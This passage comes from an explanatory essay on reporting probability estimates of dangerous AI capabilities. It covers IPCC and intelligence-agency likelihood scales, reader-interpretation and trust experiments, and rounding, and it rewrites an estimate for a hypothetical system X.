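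A single distribution is usually the better choice for system X's success rate, because more runs will correct a poor starting assumption. Even Lohn accepts that ordinary probability often suits cyber intrusions, which are common enough to produce statistics. For an unprecedented catastrophe, repeating the calculation with several defensible starting assumptions and reporting all the answers is more informative. An analyst who has to give one number can rate the knowledge behind it as strong, moderate or weak, a practice Wilson and colleagues take from risk science. A 15% estimate based on weak knowledge would be a reason to consider further tests before deciding on the expensive safeguards.

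## How can a range be reported without false precision?

After judging a probability and the strength of the knowledge behind it, an analyst still has to report both in a way that readers will interpret correctly. Climate scientists and intelligence agencies have worked on this problem for more than 20 years. They use a fixed list of words for probabilities and a separate rating for the evidence.

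### Likelihood and confidence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, uses "likelihood" for the probability of an outcome and "confidence" for the strength of a finding. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines each likelihood term as a range of probabilities, so "likely" means 66% to 100%. Confidence runs from "very low" to "very high" and depends on the quality of the evidence and the degree of agreement. It isn't a probability, so "medium confidence" doesn't mean 50%. The note also bars authors from writing "about as likely as not" when they mean that they don't know.

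Mastrandrea and colleagues tie the precision of a finding to the state of knowledge. When a process is poorly understood, authors should describe only the evidence and the agreement. If they know only the direction of a change, or its size only to within a factor of ten, they may add a confidence rating. If they can give a range, they should attach a probability to it where possible. They should give the probability of an event, or a full distribution, only when their confidence is high or very high.

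If AI analysts followed that last rule strictly, they would publish hardly any probabilities for dangerous capabilities, and developers would have a respectable reason to say only that they "cannot rule out" a capability. It seems better to publish the probability and say that the evidence behind it is weak. Wilson and colleagues report some consensus among risk scientists that a probability should be paired with a judgement about the strength of the knowledge behind it.

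US intelligence agencies follow *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence that is better known as ICD 203. It bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. Someone who reads "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" might remember only the word "high". Analysts should also name the assumptions behind a judgement, identify signs that would change it, and explain how it differs from their previous one.

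The evidence ratings have caused more trouble than the probability words. National Intelligence University researchers found that ICD 203 required confidence levels without defining them, so agencies used them inconsistently. *Confident, likely, or both* mentions similar criticism of the IPCC's scales. UK analysts choose a rating of high, moderate or low after answering set questions about their information, methods and how quickly the situation is changing. They also have to explain where the remaining uncertainty comes from, which is more useful than the rating.

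The three lists of probability words overlap, but the numbers behind them differ.

| IPCC | US intelligence | UK intelligence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Virtually certain: 99–100% | Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: 95% to under 100% |
| Very likely: 90–100% | Very likely: 80–95% | Highly likely: 80–90% |
| Likely: 66–100% | Likely: 55–80% | Likely: 55–75% |
| About as likely as not: 33–66% | Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: 40% to under 50% |
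| Unlikely: 0–33% | Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: 25–35% |
| Very unlikely: 0–10% | Very unlikely: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: 10–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% | Almost no chance: 1–5% | Remote chance: above 0 to 5% |

A 15% chance is "unlikely" on the IPCC's scale but "very unlikely" on the scale US intelligence analysts use. The IPCC's terms also overlap, so an outcome with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely".

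According to the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), British analysts use words so that readers don't think a judgement is more precise than it is. The UK scale has gaps for the same reason, as Defence Intelligence's *communicating probability* (2023) explains. But the gaps leave British analysts with no word for a 50% chance. The three sets of branch weights for system X gave means of 11%, 16% and 22%. The first two are "highly unlikely", but the third falls in a gap, so the analyst would have to move it a few points up or down, which makes the estimate less accurate without showing the reader how uncertain it is.

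### What readers think "very likely" means

These scales work only if readers know the definitions or guess them correctly. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked people to read sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and write down the probability that each term conveyed. Their answers differed significantly from the IPCC's definitions, even when they had the definitions in front of them.

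The participants came from a single university community, according to Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014), but the researchers later found the same problem in a representative sample of Americans. Budescu, Por and colleagues then repeated the work with 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages, in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*. People generally took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Of about 10,000 people, 27% interpreted the terms as the IPCC does when they saw only the words, and 40% did when they also saw the numbers, according to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*.

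Part of the pull towards 50% is unavoidable, because anyone who misreads a term that means 0–10% can only err upwards. Whatever the cause, a regulator who reads that a model is "very unlikely" to be dangerous may assume a higher risk than the developer meant, and one who reads "very likely" may assume a lower one. Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn that readers may interpret the same word differently if the possible consequences are severe, as they are for most of the capabilities that worry AI analysts.

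Printing the definitions in an appendix does little to solve this. EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, written for European food safety experts, summarises several of these experiments and concludes that giving people the conversion table helped only slightly. Some readers put the terms in the wrong order. Budescu (2016) recommends putting the numbers next to the word and letting authors narrow the standard range when their evidence allows it, as in "likely (65%–75%)". Even with numbers, 60% of the people in the international study misread the terms, so an analyst who has a number could reasonably drop the word. In its own rules, the IPCC prefers giving the number alone when authors have enough information.

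### Do ranges cost trust?

Some communicators leave out ranges because they fear that admitting uncertainty will make readers trust them less. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), using four online experiments with 4,249 people in total and a field experiment with 1,531 BBC News website readers.

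In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. A second group also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group saw the estimate with a verbal caveat that there was some uncertainty and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Everyone then rated how much they trusted the number and the people who had written it.

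| What people saw | Trust in the number (out of 7) | Trust in the writers (out of 7) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimate only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate and range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate and verbal caveat | 3.51 | 4.19 |

Only the verbal caveat reduced trust significantly. When van der Bles and colleagues combined the four online experiments, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and the caveat lowered it by 0.55. The range had almost no effect on trust in the source. The caveat probably lowered trust more because it sets no limits on the error, so readers can imagine one of any size.

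In other experiments, adding "an estimated" before a number did not make readers think it was less certain, so an AI developer who writes "an estimated 15%" has not told most readers that there is a range. In one experiment, giving a range without a best estimate lowered trust, and so did writing "±99,000", but giving the best estimate followed by both bounds did not. The "±" format made no significant difference in the next experiment, so the evidence against it is weak.

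Readers also paid little attention to the width of the range. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled it, people's ratings of how uncertain the number was did not change significantly. Most readers don't know whether a range of 142,000 around an unemployment figure is wide or narrow. The researchers' own article swaps the labels, calling the half-width range a 99.99% interval and the double-width one a 68% interval, although a narrower range is less likely to contain the true figure. Since even specialists can make this mistake in print, an analyst should say in plain words what a range means, such as "we think there is a one in ten chance that the true figure is higher than this".

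Readers on the BBC website saw that unemployment had risen to 3.9%, and some also saw the range "between 3.7% and 4.1%". The range did not reduce their trust in the figure or in the statisticians, but it was very narrow, and readers already trusted the statisticians.

Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, tested wider ranges in the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic. They told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17% of infected people aged 70 to 80 needed hospital care, and gave some of them a range of 10% to 34%, which is almost as lopsided as the first range for system X, 5% to 40%. The range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points out of seven and the caveat lowered it by 0.26. Only the caveat significantly lowered trust in the source. A second study, with 2,309 people in the UK, compared estimates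 of current deaths with forecasts for the next week. Ranges had no significant effect on trust in either, which is encouraging for AI analysts because many of their estimates are forecasts.

Some results are less favourable. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding* reports randomised trials in which showing a margin of error with a plain-language summary made health information seem less trustworthy in Norway, though not significantly so in the United States. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, a review, suggests that people may respond better to narrow ranges than to wide ones. That gives communicators an incentive to publish ranges that are too narrow.

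It can also be right to trust a number a little less. As van der Bles and colleagues acknowledge, someone who learns that a 17% figure could be 34% should rely on it less. However, their participants were members of the public reading official statistics. None was a regulator deciding whether to believe a company about its own product, and a regulator might be more suspicious of a wide range, or of a narrow one.

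### What rounding loses

Numbers next to words help readers, but writers still have to decide how precise the numbers should be. The US Defense Intelligence Agency tried putting percentages in two of its main products as early as January 1976, according to a CIA article. A common objection is that the digits in such judgements are meaningless, which is why the UK uses words.

Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) tested this objection in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, using 888,328 forecasts of geopolitical events. They replaced the forecasters' numbers with broader categories, including ones that match the words intelligence analysts use, and scored the forecasts again. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate, and the best forecasters lost the most accuracy, which shows that their precise numbers contained information that rounding removed.

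The Brier score shows how the loss grows. If the true chance of an event is p and a forecaster reports q, the average penalty rises by

(p − q)²

compared with reporting p. Suppose a well-calibrated forecaster's estimates are spread evenly over the US band for "unlikely", 20% to 45%. Replacing them all with the midpoint adds an average of 0.0052 to the penalty. Rounding them to the nearest 5% adds only 0.0002, which is 25 times less. Most of the benefit of precise numbers therefore survives moderate rounding.

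For rare events, the Brier score understates the effect of imprecise estimates. Estimates of 1% and 4% both count as "almost no chance" on the US scale, and substituting one for the other adds less than 0.001 to the penalty. But in the earlier example of a $500 million loss, safeguards costing $10 million were worth adding whenever the chance of danger was above 2%. A developer that told its board only that there was "almost no chance" would have left out the information the board needed to decide whether to add them.

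Friedman and colleagues' result applies most clearly to people who have shown they can forecast. Their forecasters answered many questions and learned how accurate they had been, but nobody has a record of forecasting AI catastrophes. Precise figures are easier to justify for next year's benchmark scores than for the yearly chance of an engineered epidemic.

The experiments on readers and the forecasting results are compatible, because readers see only the published figure, while the analyst needs the digits to calculate it. The analyst should keep every digit in the working file and round once, at the end. Rounding earlier can cause large errors. If system X completes each of five independent steps 74% of the time, it finishes the task 22% of the time. At 66% per step, it finishes 13% of the time. Rounding both step rates to 70% first would give 17% in both cases. Unrounded figures also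 let someone score the forecasts later or see that an estimate has moved slightly in response to new evidence.

The width of a range is a good guide to how far to round the published figures. A reasonable rule is to round to a step no larger than about a fifth of the width. The 35-point range for system X allows rounding to the nearest 5 percentage points, while a range of 14% to 18% needs whole percentage points or finer. If the upper bound is many times the lower one, as in Righetti's range of 0.02% to 1.4% for the yearly chance of a bioterrorist epidemic, one significant figure is enough. Analysts should round bounds outwards, so that the range still contains at least the stated share of their belief. They should not round an estimate across a decision threshold, such as from 1.6% to 2% when safeguards become mandatory at 2%.

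### Four statements about AI systems

AI developers and testers have no shared scale like the IPCC's. The table compares four statements from 2026, all discussed earlier. It covers only the statements, and the documents they come from contain more detail.

| Statement | Best estimate | Bounds and confidence level | Test conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AISI: Claude Mythos Preview finished a simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts | 30%, from the count | None, but a reader can calculate them | One 32-step attack |
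| METR: Mythos Preview has a 50% time horizon of "at least 16 hours" | Only a minimum | 8.5 to 55 hours, 95% | METR's own set of tasks |
| Anthropic: Claude Opus 5.5 does not reach the CB-2 weapons threshold | None | None | None |
| OpenAI: it cannot rule out that GPT-6 Astra is at the Critical level for cyber attack | None | None | None |

AISI's wording is simple and surprisingly good. Readers can see from "3 of 10" how little evidence there is, whereas "30%" could have come from 1,000 attempts. They can also calculate the Wilson interval of 11% to 60% from it, although few will, and AISI could easily print the interval. METR gives a full interval with a confidence level, but readers could easily mistake "at least 16 hours" for the interval's lower bound.

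The two developers' statements contain no numbers, so a reader can't tell how likely either developer thinks it is that the model is over the threshold.

Each statement also needs a date and a model version. AISI's result of 3 of 10 was out of date within a month, when a later checkpoint scored 6 of 10.

A standard form could make such omissions obvious. Many researchers have proposed "impact cards" that summarise an AI system's risks, but Wilson and colleagues find that these contain little about uncertainty. In their review of AI hiring tools, only one of 21 common fairness measures could express a probability. They propose an "AI Risk Report Card" that includes the severity of an outcome and the uncertainty about it, but they say nobody has yet tested whether it helps readers.

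### Rewriting "16.1%"

Suppose an analyst writes, "System X has a 16.1% chance of completing the network task." The figure is the weighted mean from the logic tree, and other reasonable weights gave 11% or 22%, so it has at least one digit too many. The sentence also omits the range, the date, the test conditions and the main reason for doubt.

The range has to come from the same calculation as the mean. If the analyst gives each branch a Beta distribution with the standard deviation stated earlier (12, 7 and 2 points) and combines the three by weight, 80% of the belief about the success rate lies between about 1% and 40%. A better statement would be:

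> As of 7 October 2026, we think there is about a one in six chance that system X would complete the specified network task on its first run, working unaided with standard tools and a 12-hour limit. Over many such runs, we think its success rate would be between 1% and 40%, with a one in ten chance that it is lower and a one in ten chance that it is higher. The evidence for this estimate is weak, because nobody has run system X on the full task. Most of the uncertainty is about how much of its skill at short hacking exercises carries over to a longer attack. If the first full run succeeds, our estimate will rise to about 30%. If the first ten runs all fail, it will fall to about 5%. An attacker with better tools might get better results.

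The statement gives the mean for the next run and a separate range for the success rate. The upper bound happens to equal the regulator's 40% threshold from the first section, so the regulator can see at once that there is a one in ten chance of exceeding it. The rating of the evidence has its own sentence, as ODNI requires. (The 5% is slightly lower than the 5.8% calculated earlier because it allows for the range within each branch.)

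The two possible updates are the most useful part for a reader deciding whether to pay for more tests. They also make the estimate harder to defend after the fact, because the analyst has said in advance what would change it. The analyst could also answer Lohn's questions about the evidence for and against an outcome here. Good scores on short exercises are evidence for it, and there is no evidence against it yet.

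A reader may repeat only the first sentence, as MIT's website did with its finding about catastrophic risks, so the analyst should supply a short version that includes the range, such as "about one in six (80% range for the success rate: 1% to 40%)". Mastrandrea and colleagues also advise giving both sides of a probability, because people react differently to a 10% chance of dying and a 90% chance of surviving. For system X, the analyst should add that the next run would probably fail.

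### One line or three?

Drawing one line for each branch shows that the analyst has three conflicting views about system X. The usual chart, with a dot at 16% and a line from 1% to 40%, is easy to read but suggests that the analyst has one view with some error around it.

| Assumption | Weight | Mean | 80% range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test skill carries over fully | 20% | 40% | 25% to 56% |
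| It carries over partly | 50% | 15% | 7% to 24% |
| It barely carries over | 30% | 2% | 0.2% to 5% |

The three lines don't overlap, so a reader can see that the choice of assumption matters more than the uncertainty within any one line. A reader convinced that test skill carries over fully can ignore the other two lines. The analyst can make each line's thickness proportional to its weight and draw the combined range underneath. With dozens of branches the chart becomes unreadable, so it is better to group them by the assumption that makes the most difference.

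A probability curve shows the whole distribution, but many readers mistake its height for probability. On system X's combined curve, the peak near zero would be several times as high as the one near 12%, because the "barely" branch's probability is concentrated within a few percentage points. Yet that branch has only 30% of the weight, while the middle one has 50%. Separate lines for the branches avoid this problem.

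The scale of the axis can mislead as well. Righetti's range of 0.02% to 1.4% would almost disappear on an axis from 0 to 100%. A logarithmic axis makes it easy to see, but also makes METR's interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 look much less lopsided than it is. Some readers will misunderstand any of these graphs. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes focus groups in which a confidence interval on a graph about breast cancer screening confused women with less education and made them trust the information less. A caption that gives the best estimate, both bounds and the confidence level in words would help those readers, and anyone who copies the graph without the surrounding text.
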